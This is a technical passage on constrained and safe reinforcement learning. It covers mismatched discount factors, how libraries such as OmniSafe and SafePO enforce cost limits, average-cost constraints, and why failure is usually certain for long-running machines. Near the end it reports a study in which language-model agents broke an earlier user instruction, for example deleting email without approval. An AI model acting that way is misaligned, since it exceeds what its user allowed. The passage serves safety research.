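If we swap the factors, so that γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.999, early harm earns more reward per unit of discounted cost than later harm. The best policy then runs the machine hard with probability 0.01 in the first hour and gently in every later hour, so the expected harm is 0.01 hours however long the machine runs.

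The argument that a stationary policy is good enough no longer works when reward and cost have different discount factors. Each discount factor gives its own occupancy measure, and a stationary policy built to match one generally fails to match the other.

### Which factor governs the late phase

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) studies sums of discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. The penalised objective above is such a sum, with −λc as the second reward. The paper proves that in some problems, even with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy, randomised or not, falls short of the optimum by more than some fixed ε > 0. For the machine with γ_r = 0.999 and γ_c = 0.99, the λ that corresponds to the limit is about 398. At that λ, the best stationary policy never runs the machine hard and scores about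 36 below the optimum.

They also proved that a finite model always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the step number, and that is stationary from some step onward. In 1995, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extended this to problems with constraints. If any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step. Before that step, it needs at most one extra action for randomising per constraint, counted in total across all states and steps. The machine's best policy has this form, with one constraint and one random choice, at hour 916.

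*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains the part of the 1994 proof that covers the late phase. From some step onward, an optimal policy takes only actions that would be optimal if the sum with the largest discount factor were the only one, and the other sums only break ties. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends the result to discount functions made up of infinitely many such factors.

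The proof compares the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause in the sum with the largest factor to the most that the remaining sums could gain in exchange. For the machine, the loss is 0.1, the reward lost in a gentle hour, and the largest possible gain is the penalty on 100 units of discounted harm, or about 39,800. By step n, the gain has shrunk to (0.99/0.999)^n of its initial size relative to the loss. It falls below 0.1 at hour 1,425, after which no reduction in harm can justify a gentle hour. The actual switch comes earlier, at hour 917, because one gentle hour prevents only one unit of harm, while the proof allows for it preventing all future harm.

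Which discount factor is larger therefore matters for safety. If γ_r is larger, the optimal policy eventually pursues reward as if there were no constraint. Raising λ only postpones this change, by about 254 hours for every tenfold increase.

If γ_c is larger than γ_r and λ is above zero, the optimal policy eventually minimises discounted cost and uses reward only to choose between equally safe actions. This is much safer, but it can make the machine useless. Suppose gentle running has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a unit of harm each hour and switching off has none. With λ = 1, γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.999, the best policy would switch the machine off at hour 1,515 and leave it off.

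A larger γ_c also does not help if the policy already meets the limit without a penalty, because λ is then zero. The bearing that lasts 16 months is an example.

A designer who knows the model can compute the exact optimum. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost subject to a limit on another cost with a different discount factor. This covers the safety problem if we treat reward as a negative cost.

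In the extreme case, a long-run average replaces the discounted cost, and there may be no optimal policy. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* showed this for combinations of discounted and average reward. In the machine example, any finite number of hard hours leaves the average harm at zero, so delaying the switch to gentle running by another hour always improves the score. But running hard forever raises the average harm to 1, which is worse than switching at some point if harm is weighted heavily enough.

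A single discount factor can produce a similar drift if the objective is risk-sensitive. Discounting shrinks late outcomes until their spread hardly matters, so the policy gradually becomes risk-neutral. In one example from *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), the best policy changes its rule after the first four steps and scores about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy. A designer who relies on risk aversion for safety would therefore lose much of it later in the run.

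### Two time scales or missing information?

One discount factor corresponds to one random lifetime, but a sum of costs with several discount factors describes a process about which the controller has only partial information. Shwartz showed this in 2001 in *Death and Discounting*, which also showed that the factors do not, in general, describe processes that run on different time scales. A 1991 version of *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* had listed systems with different time scales among its applications, and the 1995 paper on constraints also mentions them. Feinberg and Shwartz repeat the correction in their survey, *Mixed Criteria*.

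Suppose the machine breaks down for good with probability 0.001 after every hour, and that it can harm only people who work near it. While it is running, there is also a chance of about 0.009 per hour that the last worker leaves the building and never returns. The machine is still running at hour t with probability 0.999^t, and still running with someone nearby with probability 0.99^t. The expected undiscounted reward and harm therefore equal discounted sums with factors of 0.999 and 0.99, respectively.

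Let λ be 1. A controller that could see the room would run the machine gently while someone was there and hard once everyone had left. It would not need a clock and would never hurt anyone. On average, it would earn 90 more than a controller that always ran the machine gently.

The two discount factors describe a different problem. They give harm at hour t a weight of 0.99^t whether or not anyone has left, so the policy can respond only to the time, not to whether the room is empty. If the machine is still running at hour t, the chance that someone is nearby is (0.99/0.999)^t, which equals the drift in the penalty. The best policy runs gently for 255 hours, until that chance drops below one in ten, and hard from then on. Net of the penalty, it earns about 70 more than running gently throughout, and it causes 7.7 hours of harm on average.

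That gamble would be defensible if workers left at this rate, but in an ordinary factory someone is as likely to be near the machine after 1,000 hours as on the first day. If a designer sets γ_c to 0.99 and γ_r to 0.999, the resulting policy is optimal only if the chance of anyone being there after 1,000 hours has fallen to about one in 8,500.

### Policies that cannot see the time

A neural-network policy typically receives the robot's current observations but not the number of steps since switch-on. It gives the same action probabilities for the same input at step 10 and at step 10 million, so it cannot switch at hour 917. The best it can do with the machine is run it hard in one hour in 10,000, which gives up nearly all of the extra 40 in discounted reward but avoids nearly all of the harm.

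This protection is accidental, and it disappears if the network can observe wear or anything else that acts as a clock.

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, considered only policies that always take the same action in the same state. This restriction gave up the true optimum but let them solve problems with several discount factors by mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). No practical algorithm for finding such policies was known before. For the machine, the only such policy that meets the limit is to run gently all the time.

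A designer can recover the optimum by adding the step number to the state. Carmon shows that this turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor, because the reward at each step can then include the drifting weight. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise lets the optimal action depend on state and time, in a framework where the discount factor may vary. But for a machine with γ_r above γ_c, adding the step number would also bring back the late harm.

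### Separate factors in current methods

Whether a separate discount factor for safety causes drift depends on how a method uses it. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* gives its survival estimate its own discount factor, but uses the estimate to veto actions and never adds it to the reward, so there is no penalty to fade. The veto threshold is the same at every step.

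*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to satisfy a safety limit with probability 1. It includes the remaining budget for harm in the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget has run out. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that this method uses one discount factor for the budget and another for adding up the modified reward. The penalty is part of the modified reward, so it is discounted at the same rate as the reward and keeps its size relative to it.

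But the budget grows at every step without harm, as it does in Wachi and colleagues' version of the limit. The budget is an input to the network, so until the first harm occurs, the policy can use its size to determine exactly how many steps have passed, information that an ordinary network lacks.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also describe a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues in which the penalty grows over time. When a run first exceeds its budget, the method subtracts λ/γ^t times all the cost so far from the reward, and it then subtracts λ/γ^t times the new cost at each later step. Discounting multiplies these penalties by γ^t, which leaves λ times the undiscounted cost. This is equivalent to setting γ_c to 1 for every run that goes over budget. The method works for short episodes, but on the legged robot, with γ = 0.99, the multiplier 1/γ^t would become too large for a 64-bit floating-point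 number after about 59 minutes.

Their own method uses a single discount factor to predict future reward and cost, but it doesn't discount the running total of past cost that the network receives as input. When they tried a discounted total instead, it performed substantially worse than every other variant they tested. They suggest two reasons. Safety benchmarks set their limits on undiscounted cost per episode, so an undiscounted total directly indicates how much of the limit is left. A discounted total also magnifies early costs as the run goes on, so the network's input covers a much wider range of values. They have no theoretical explanation yet.

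An undiscounted total also removes the growing allowance, because a unit of harm uses the same amount of budget at hour 1 and at hour 1,000. But the predictions of future cost still give less weight to later costs, so a bearing failure 1,000 hours away would barely affect them.

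## Which constraint does training software enforce?

Common training software also mixes undiscounted and discounted costs. It compares the undiscounted sum of an episode's costs with the limit, but uses discounted estimates of future cost to update the policy. As a result, harm after the episode ends doesn't count toward the limit, but harm late in the episode counts in full, whereas the textbook constraint J ≤ d discounts it.

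### One update

Much of this software uses a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example with a cost limit of 25. One update goes roughly as follows:

1. The current policy runs for several episodes. The software adds up the costs in each one and takes the average, which is 50 in the example.
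2. For every action in those episodes, the software estimates two *advantages*. The reward advantage is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and the cost advantage is the same comparison for cost.
3. Since 50 is more than 25, the software raises λ.
4. It scores each action by (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage)/(1 + λ) and makes actions with high scores more likely.

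In the example, λ starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035. SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the first update raises λ by about 0.035 however large the excess is. An action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 10 starts with a score of 0.99, which falls to 0.62 after one update and is negative after about three.

The discount factor affects only the advantages. *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for another library, OmniSafe, puts the mean episode cost where the theory has J. In its code, OmniSafe (2023) likewise adds up each episode's original costs without weights, and its Lagrangian algorithm uses the mean of those totals to update λ before it updates the policy. To compute the advantages, OmniSafe applies a single γ to both reward and cost. A third library, FSRL, also uses one γ for both, with a default of 0.99. SafePO's settings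 list one γ of 0.99 and none specifically for cost, so it very probably works the same way. Unequal factors make the penalty drift relative to the reward, and a shared factor avoids this.

The undiscounted check can detect late harm that has little effect on the advantages. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors at its first step and can't turn back. The shorter corridor earns an extra discounted reward of 1, but after 900 steps it leads to an area where every step has a cost of 1. In a 1,000-step episode the cost is 100, four times the limit, so λ keeps rising. But at the first step, the discounted cost of the shorter corridor is only 0.99^900 × 100, or about 0.012. The robot prefers the longer corridor only once λ exceeds about 85, when it would also give up 85 units of reward to avoid one unit of immediate cost.

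In practice, the signal from that late cost may be even weaker. The usual method of estimating advantages multiplies γ by a second parameter, typically 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the direct influence of later events is therefore multiplied by 0.9405 for each step of delay, which corresponds to a horizon of about 17 steps. Costs beyond that horizon have to affect the decision through the *critic*, a neural network that learns to predict future cost from the current state.

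### What a limit of 25 means

The number 25 comes from Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. A step has a cost of 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Every episode in their experiments lasted 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe at 2.5 per cent of steps on average. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the designer.

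"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports three undiscounted measures, which are the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. Its results also help to explain why Lagrangian methods became so common. Across the 18 tasks, the average amount by which constrained policy optimization exceeded the cost limit was 59 per cent of the amount for an unconstrained algorithm. For a Lagrangian version of that algorithm, it was only 3 per cent. However, the Lagrangian version earned only 24 per cent of the unconstrained algorithm's reward, while constrained policy optimization earned 78 per cent.

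The newer Safety-Gymnasium also cuts off its goal-reaching tasks at 1,000 steps. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after 10 million training steps, again with a cost limit of 25. The Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm) had an average cost above the limit in six of them.

To convert this limit into a discounted one, we need to know when the costs occur. If they are spread evenly, the expected cost is 0.025 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. Other patterns give very different results:

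| When the robot is unsafe | Cost per 1,000-step episode | Discounted cost J |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent of steps, spread evenly | 25 | 2.5 |
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| The last 25 steps | 25 | 0.0012 |
| The first 3 steps | 3 | 2.97 |
| Every step from step 367 onwards | 633 | 2.5 |

The first three patterns all meet the episode limit exactly, yet their discounted costs differ by a factor of up to 18,000. A designer who replaced the episode limit with J ≤ 2.5 would reject a robot that is unsafe for three steps at the start and accept one that is unsafe for nearly two-thirds of the episode. Copying the number 25 without converting it would be worse, because with evenly spread costs, J ≤ 25 allows the robot to be unsafe a quarter of the time.

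### Decisions late in an episode

The software departs from the textbook objective in another way. To reduce J, an algorithm needs the gradient of J, which tells it the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The exact formula for the gradient weights the decision at step t by γ^t, just as J weights a cost at step t.

Policy-gradient code usually omits the discount weight γ^t for step t. OmniSafe doesn't apply it to the advantages, and its documented formula for Lagrangian PPO doesn't include it either. Decisions at steps 0 and 600 therefore have equal weight in the update.

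This doesn't change the estimated cost of any particular state, but it changes how much a late cost matters overall. A cost at step k is part of the estimate for step k and for every step before it. If we add up the estimates for all steps with equal weights, the cost at step k counts

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^k = (1 − γ^(k+1))/(1 − γ)

times. With γ = 0.99, that is once for a cost at step 0, about 64 times at step 100 and nearly 100 times at step 600. With the textbook weights, early costs matter most. Without them, all costs after the first few hundred steps matter about equally, which is closer to a concern with average cost per step. It is not the same thing, though, because each decision still takes the blame mainly for costs that follow soon after it. The update is no longer the exact gradient of J, and it isn't the gradient of the undiscounted total either.

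The omission can help with long-running systems. Suppose the factory machine, whose bearing wears out after 1,000 hours of hard running, is trained in episodes of 2,000 hours. Running hard throughout has an episode cost of 1,000, so λ rises. Under the textbook constraint, λ would have stayed at zero because this policy meets the limit. After 999 hours of hard running, another hard hour adds 99 to the discounted cost from that point. The software uses the full 99, whereas the textbook weight would shrink it to 0.0043. Once λ passes about 0.1, running gently from that hour on scores better, and the update pushes the policy strongly in that direction.

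### When time runs out

An episode can end because of an event, such as a fall that the robot can't recover from, or because it reached its time limit. After such an event there are no more costs, so the correct estimate of future cost is zero. At a time limit the robot could have carried on, so the software needs to estimate the costs that would have followed.

OmniSafe uses zero after a real ending. It uses the critic's prediction for the last state after a time limit, or when a round of data collection stops in the middle of an episode. A comment in FSRL explains the same distinction between real endings and time limits.

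Code that treats a time limit as a real ending makes the cost estimates too low. Suppose the robot has an expected cost of 0.025 at every step, so that the correct estimate is always 2.5. With m steps left before the time limit, the mistaken code would instead give

2.5 × (1 − 0.99^m),

which is 1.6 with 100 steps left and 0.24 with 10 steps left. If the critic can't see the clock, it can't tell these situations apart and learns roughly their average. For 1,000-step episodes this is about 2.25, or 10 per cent too low. For 100-step episodes it is about 0.93, or 63 per cent too low. In terms of the random stop, the error adds a second stop that is certain to come at the time limit.

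Handling real endings correctly can give an agent a reason to end the episode early. If a robot is stuck in a hazard that costs 1 per step, falling over ends the episode and avoids all the remaining cost. To make falling unattractive, the designer has to include its full harm in the cost of the final step.

Even when both kinds of ending are handled correctly, the update uses two different time horizons. λ is set by checking costs over exactly 1,000 equally weighted steps, while the critic predicts discounted costs over an infinite horizon.

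### Sensitivity to the penalty weight and the limit

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the results depend on λ and the limit. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and repeated each run ten times. They compared the best fixed value with two automatic rules, each at two cost limits. The study took 2,480 training runs.

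The best λ varied greatly between tasks. The reward lost by tightening the cost limit also varied within tasks. In PointCircle, lowering the limit below about 20 sacrificed a lot of reward, while raising it above 20 gained little.

The simpler automatic rule changes λ in proportion to the excess cost. The other, a PID rule borrowed from control engineering, also responds directly to the current excess. Across the four navigation tasks, the simple rule kept the average cost within a limit of 10 in all four but within a limit of 25 in only one. The PID rule met the limit of 10 in one task and the limit of 25 in three. The average cost under the simple rule was never more than 1.7 above the limit, whereas under the PID rule it was 27 in PointGoal with a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID rule, so a better-tuned version might do better. A benchmark that used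 only the usual limit of 25 would have favoured the PID rule, even though it did worse at 10.

Individual training runs can also exceed the limit even when the average cost is within it. For HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the best fixed λ gave an average cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across training runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, and they recommend testing every method at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal.

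Their paper also shows how the stated constraint can differ from the one the software enforces. It defines the constraint in the textbook way, with a discounted cost, and uses γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost. A step in these tasks costs at most 1, so J can never exceed 100, and a limit of 400 on it would not restrict anything. The limit makes sense only for the undiscounted episode cost, and that is how OmniSafe, the software they used, applies it.

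### After step 1,000

The average cost of a 1,000-step episode is weak evidence about the cost of a longer run. Suppose one robot is unsafe at 2.5 per cent of its steps, spread evenly, while another is safe for 975 steps and then enters a hazard it never leaves. Both have an episode cost of 25. If they continued to 10,000 steps without a reset, the first would have a cost of 250 and the second a cost of 9,025.

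Running more episodes doesn't solve this. Ten million training steps make 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and Safety Gym rearranges the hazards at the start of each one. This variety tests whether a robot can cope with new surroundings, but not whether it stays safe as its motors heat up or its sensors drift, because each episode starts afresh.

The critic's predictions can't account for harm beyond the time limit if that harm never appears in the training data. If the factory machine trains in 1,000-hour episodes and starts each one with a new bearing, the data never include harm from a worn bearing. The critic therefore doesn't learn to predict that harm, and running the machine hard gets the best possible safety score.

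Some scores are even less informative about longer runs because the algorithm cuts the episode short. OmniSafe's benchmark includes early-terminated versions of two algorithms, which stop an episode when its cost budget runs out. In five of the eight navigation tasks, each has an average cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation. The robots evidently used up the budget in every test episode, and the cost would have kept rising if the episodes had continued.

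Even a robot that meets the limit and has a steady rate of harm may not be acceptable in long use. At a rate of 0.025 per step, the legged robot would have about 1.3 million unsafe steps during its month in the owner's house.

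## Does a limit on long-run average cost solve the problem?

For a system with no planned end, a designer can drop the discount factor and limit the average cost instead. If C_n is a policy's expected total cost over the first n steps, its average cost is

g = the limit of C_n/n as n grows.

Late steps then count as much as early ones. The factory machine that always runs hard has g = 1, because its bearing is worn out at every step from 1,000 onwards. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.0001 per step gives J = 0.01, so the natural counterpart of J ≤ 0.01 is g ≤ 0.0001. Always running hard meets the limit on J but exceeds the limit on g by a factor of 10,000.

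### The limit as γ approaches 1

The two measures agree when γ is close enough to 1. To see why, first write J in terms of the running totals:

J = (1 − γ)(C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …).

The cost at step t is part of every total from C_(t+1) onwards, and (1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t, which is the right weight. Now let a_n = C_n/n be the average over the first n steps, and multiply both sides by 1 − γ:

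(1 − γ)J = Σ (1 − γ)² n γ^(n−1) a_n.

The weights on the right add up to 1, so (1 − γ)J is a weighted average of a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, the mean run length under these weights is 199 steps. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of early terms approaches 0, and (1 − γ)J approaches the limit of the a_n if that limit exists. In a model with finitely many states and a policy that uses the same rule at every step, the limit always exists and equals g.

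Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, use a more detailed version of this result, which goes back to David Blackwell in 1962:

J = g/(1 − γ) + b + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The constant b is the *bias*, the total amount by which expected costs over the whole run exceed g per step. For the hard policy, b is −1,000, because each of the first 1,000 steps has a cost of 0 instead of 1.

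### How close to 1 is close enough?

For the hard policy, (1 − γ)J is γ^1000, which is 0.00004 with γ = 0.99, 0.37 with 0.999, 0.905 with 0.9999 and 0.990 with 0.99999. For (1 − γ)J to be within 0.01 of the true average, the effective horizon has to be about 100 times the bearing's life.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) uses a general rule of this kind. The gap between (1 − γ)J and g is at most (1 − γ)H, where H bounds the difference in bias between any two starting states. Here the bias is 0 when starting with a worn bearing and −1,000 when starting with a new one, so H is 1,000.

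H can also be large because a system settles slowly. Suppose a robot has a safe mode and an unsafe one, and switches between them with probability 0.00001 per step. In the long run it spends half its time in the unsafe mode, so g = 0.5. But if it starts in the safe mode, (1 − γ)J is about 0.001 with γ = 0.99. H is 50,000, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires an effective horizon of five million steps.

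Learning from samples requires still longer horizons. Wei and colleagues' algorithm solves a discounted problem with 1 − γ = ε/(16(B + H)), where ε is the accepted error and B bounds the expected time until the system enters the states it will keep returning to. For the bearing, with B = H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 3.2 million steps, or 365 years at one decision an hour. If the learned policy must meet the limit exactly, and the safest policy's average cost is only 0.1 below that limit, the horizon rises to 256 million steps.

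A related question is when the best discounted policy is also the best for the average. The answers so far concern problems without a cost limit. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that every finite model has a discount factor above which this is true, and gives a bound on it. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound for the average alone that is tight on an example. Blackwell optimality requires one policy to be best for every γ sufficiently close to 1. According to *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), reaching the threshold for Blackwell optimality may require an effective horizon of the order of 2^(n/3) in a model with n states, which is about a million steps for 60 states.

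Training often deteriorates long before γ gets this high. Zhang and Ross tested TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a standard algorithm, with several discount factors on three simulated robots. The best discount factor was 0.99 for two of the robots and 0.95 for the humanoid. This is a good reason to train on the average directly.

### ACPO

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) do this for constrained problems in *ACPO*. They argue that discounted costs lead training towards policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". The hard-running machine is a clear example. Their algorithm, average-constrained policy optimization, adapts constrained policy optimization, which changes the policy in small steps and predicts each new policy's cost from data collected under the old one.

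The theory behind the discounted method bounds the error of that prediction. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the bound is

2γεD/(1 − γ).

Here D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. Take ε = 1 and D = 0.001, a very small change. The bound is 0.2 with γ = 0.99, 2 with 0.999 and 20 with 0.9999. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the average cost can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once γ is above about 0.998. It goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross had already proved this in 2021, and Agnihotri and colleagues give essentially the same proof.

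Both papers replace the factor γ/(1 − γ) with a constant k that stays finite as long as the influence of the starting state eventually fades. The error in predicting the new average cost is then at most 2kεD. Zhang and Ross set k to one less than Kemeny's constant, which is the mean number of steps needed to reach a state picked at random in proportion to how often the system visits it. Agnihotri and colleagues use 1/√(1 − λ), where λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix that is closer to 1 when the starting state's influence fades more slowly. Both papers take the largest value of k over all policies. Agnihotri and colleagues present their bound as the tighter one.

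A two-state example shows that Agnihotri and colleagues' bound is too tight. Suppose a safe robot becomes unsafe with probability 0.01 per step. An unsafe robot recovers with probability 0.5 per step under the old policy and 0.01 under the new one, so the average cost rises from about 0.02 to 0.5. The policies differ only in the unsafe state, where the old one spends 2 per cent of its time, so D is about 0.02. ε is 0.96, and the predicted new cost is 0.04. Agnihotri and colleagues' k of 7.1 gives an upper bound of 0.30, well below the true cost. Zhang and Ross's k of 50 gives an upper bound of 1.9, which is correct but useless because the cost can't exceed 1.

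ACPO's guarantee on how far one update can exceed the cost limit relies on the smaller constant, so the proof of that guarantee fails. But the algorithm never computes the constant, and the experiments don't depend on it.

In those experiments, simulated robots collected objects or moved in a circle, and two traffic tasks required setting the lights in a grid of nine junctions and steering vehicles through a bottleneck. When a simple point robot collected objects, ACPO's average reward was 52.5 per cent higher than that of constrained policy optimization and 36.1 per cent higher than that of a close variant. For a four-legged robot, the advantages were 41.1 and 61.5 per cent, and ACPO met the cost limit. It exceeded the limit more often in the traffic tasks, though Agnihotri and colleagues report that it did better than every alternative.

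These results provide little evidence about long-term safety because each evaluation lasted 1,000 steps, one effective horizon at the γ = 0.999 used for the discounted methods. Given what Zhang and Ross found about high discount factors, part of ACPO's advantage may come from easier training.

Zhang and Ross have better evidence on long runs, but it concerns reward rather than a cost limit. They trained the humanoid to run using discounted TRPO and a version that maximises average reward. The average-reward version scored 50.1 per cent higher in evaluations of up to 1,000 steps and 913 per cent higher in evaluations of up to 10,000. Half of the discounted policy's runs ended in a fall within about 450 steps, while the average-reward policy completed all 10 of its 10,000-step runs. They also used their constrained version, another method abbreviated to ACPO, to keep robots' average speed below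 a threshold in 1,000-step tests.

### Guarantees since 2024

Much of the recent theory concerns how much harm a system causes while it is still learning, which depends on which states it can return to. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022), in *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*, assume that the model is *ergodic*, meaning that any policy can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. Under that assumption, the total cost above the limit after T steps grows roughly like √T, so the excess per step tends to zero.

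A weaker assumption is that the model is *weakly communicating*, meaning that some policy leads from each state to every other, apart from states that the system leaves for good under every policy. According to the monograph *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024), this is the largest class for which one can hope for guarantees that cover every model. The practical algorithm it presents for this class has a total excess of order T^(2/3). In May 2026, Yu, Baek and Lee proved in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that the right penalty on cost recovers the best reward achievable within the limit. They also obtained a total excess of order T^(2/3) for a broader type of model that can have very many states.

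In September 2026, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee) reduced this to √T. Its algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to achieve that rate for weakly communicating models with finitely many states. Over the legged robot's month of 51.84 million steps, √T is 7,200 and T^(2/3) is about 139,000. The actual guarantees multiply these figures by large constants, which in the new paper include the square of the number of states.

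The algorithm adds a running total z to the state. Each step adds its cost to z and subtracts the limit. A function Φ converts z into a penalty. The penalty is zero while z is zero or negative, and above zero it grows quadratically at first and then linearly. At each step, the learner receives the ordinary reward minus the increase in Φ. When the increases are summed over a run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the total penalty is Φ at the final z.

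This means that harmless steps can offset harmful ones. With a limit of 0.0001, a violation adds 0.9999 to z and each harmless step subtracts 0.0001. A robot that has a thousand violations in its first minute can therefore erase the whole penalty by taking only harmless steps for the next six days. The paper also measures violation as a sum in which harmless steps offset harmful ones.

The guarantee also has demanding conditions. The learner must know in advance the reward and cost of every action, and a margin by which some policy stays below the limit. Some optimal policy must have the same average reward and cost from every starting state. The running time is polynomial but grows like T^(5/2), so the month-long run would take about 2 × 10^19 operations before multiplying by the numbers of states and actions. The main test, on a small artificial model, ran for 32,000 steps, or 27 minutes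 at the robot's control rate.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) handles uncertain models by limiting the average cost under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. It assumes that each policy has a single long-run distribution over states, so the average doesn't depend on where the system starts.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In an ergodic model no damage is permanent, because the system eventually returns from every damaged state to an undamaged one under every policy. The weakly communicating assumption also excludes the bearing, because gentle running can keep it sound forever but no action makes a worn one new. A designer who knows the model can use a limit on average cost to reject the hard policy, but these guarantees don't cover a learner running that machine. Yu, Baek and Lee leave open whether their result on penalties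 extends to models with several groups of states that the system can't leave once it enters.

Wei and colleagues cover such models, but their learner has a simulator that can produce a sample transition from any state on request, so it can learn about worn bearings without wearing out a real one. The learner also outputs a mixture of policies, from which it draws one at the start of a run and follows it forever. Only the average over the draws has to meet the limit. A mixture that ran one machine in 10,000 hard forever, and all the others gently, would satisfy g ≤ 0.0001.

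The more serious weakness of average cost is that, by definition, it ignores any finite number of falls. If a robot falls once at a cost of K, then C_n never exceeds K, so the average tends to zero as n grows, however large K is. A robot that is in violation at every step of its first month and never again has an average cost of zero, although its discounted cost is practically 100.

In Zhang and Ross's formula, the harm from a single fall appears only in the bias b, which disappears as γ approaches 1 if J is multiplied by 1 − γ. Without that multiplication, J still reflects the harm. For the robot that falls with probability 0.0001 at each step, J rises towards 1 as γ does. Raising γ towards 1 while keeping the limit J ≤ 0.01 therefore rules this robot out, whereas switching to a limit on average cost allows it.

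If the designer counted a fallen robot as unsafe at every later step, any robot with a constant failure hazard above zero would have a long-run average cost of 1, because it would eventually fall. The limit would exclude all such robots, and the average cost would not distinguish a robot expected to last a million years from one that falls within a minute.

Zhang and Ross avoided the problem by making falls repairable. During training, a robot that fell incurred a cost of 100 and continued from a random starting state. With a hazard of 0.0001 per step, falls add about 0.01 to the average cost per step, which a limit can control. This is sensible in a simulator, or for a machine that someone can repair at a known price, but no repair or reset can undo the harm if the robot falls on a child.

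The table compares four systems at γ = 0.99. The first two are the robots with a single failure, where only the first violation has a cost. In the fourth, a fault occurs with probability 0.0001 at each step, has a cost of 1, and is gone by the next step.

| System | Discounted cost J | Average cost g | Chance of a violation in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain single failure at step 459 | 0.0099 | 0 | 100% |
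| Single failure with hazard 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0 | 99.995% |
| Bearing worn out from step 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1 | 100% |
| Repairable fault, probability 0.0001 per step | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99.995% |

All four systems meet the discounted limit of 0.01. The average limit of 0.0001 improves on this by excluding the bearing, but it allows both single failures, so a designer who imposed both limits would still accept those two systems. A stricter average limit wouldn't exclude them either, since even g = 0 would exclude only the bearing and the repairable fault.

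## How should a limit be set for a system with no planned end?

A robot that is certain to fall once can meet both a discounted limit and a limit on average cost. Limiting the probability that it ever falls to, say, 5 per cent would rule out such a robot, but for most real machines no policy can meet that limit.

### Why failure is usually certain

A system eventually fails if its failure hazard never drops below some positive number. If this is true under every policy, no policy can meet a limit below 100 per cent on the probability of ever failing.

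Failure can be certain even if the hazard falls over time. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens whenever lower bounds on the hazard at successive steps add up to infinity, even if the steps are not independent. For example, if the hazard is 1/n at each step n, starting from step 2, it tends to zero, but so does the chance of surviving through step n, which is also 1/n. If the hazard is 1/n² instead, the sum is finite and the chance of surviving forever is one half. A limit on the probability of ever failing therefore makes sense only for a machine that keeps getting safer, and quickly, whereas wear makes a machine less safe.

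They study software agents built on language models, which may break an instruction given many messages earlier, such as never to delete email without approval. In 11.5 per cent of test cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did a task safely when the user repeated the instruction but unsafely when the instruction appeared only earlier in the conversation.

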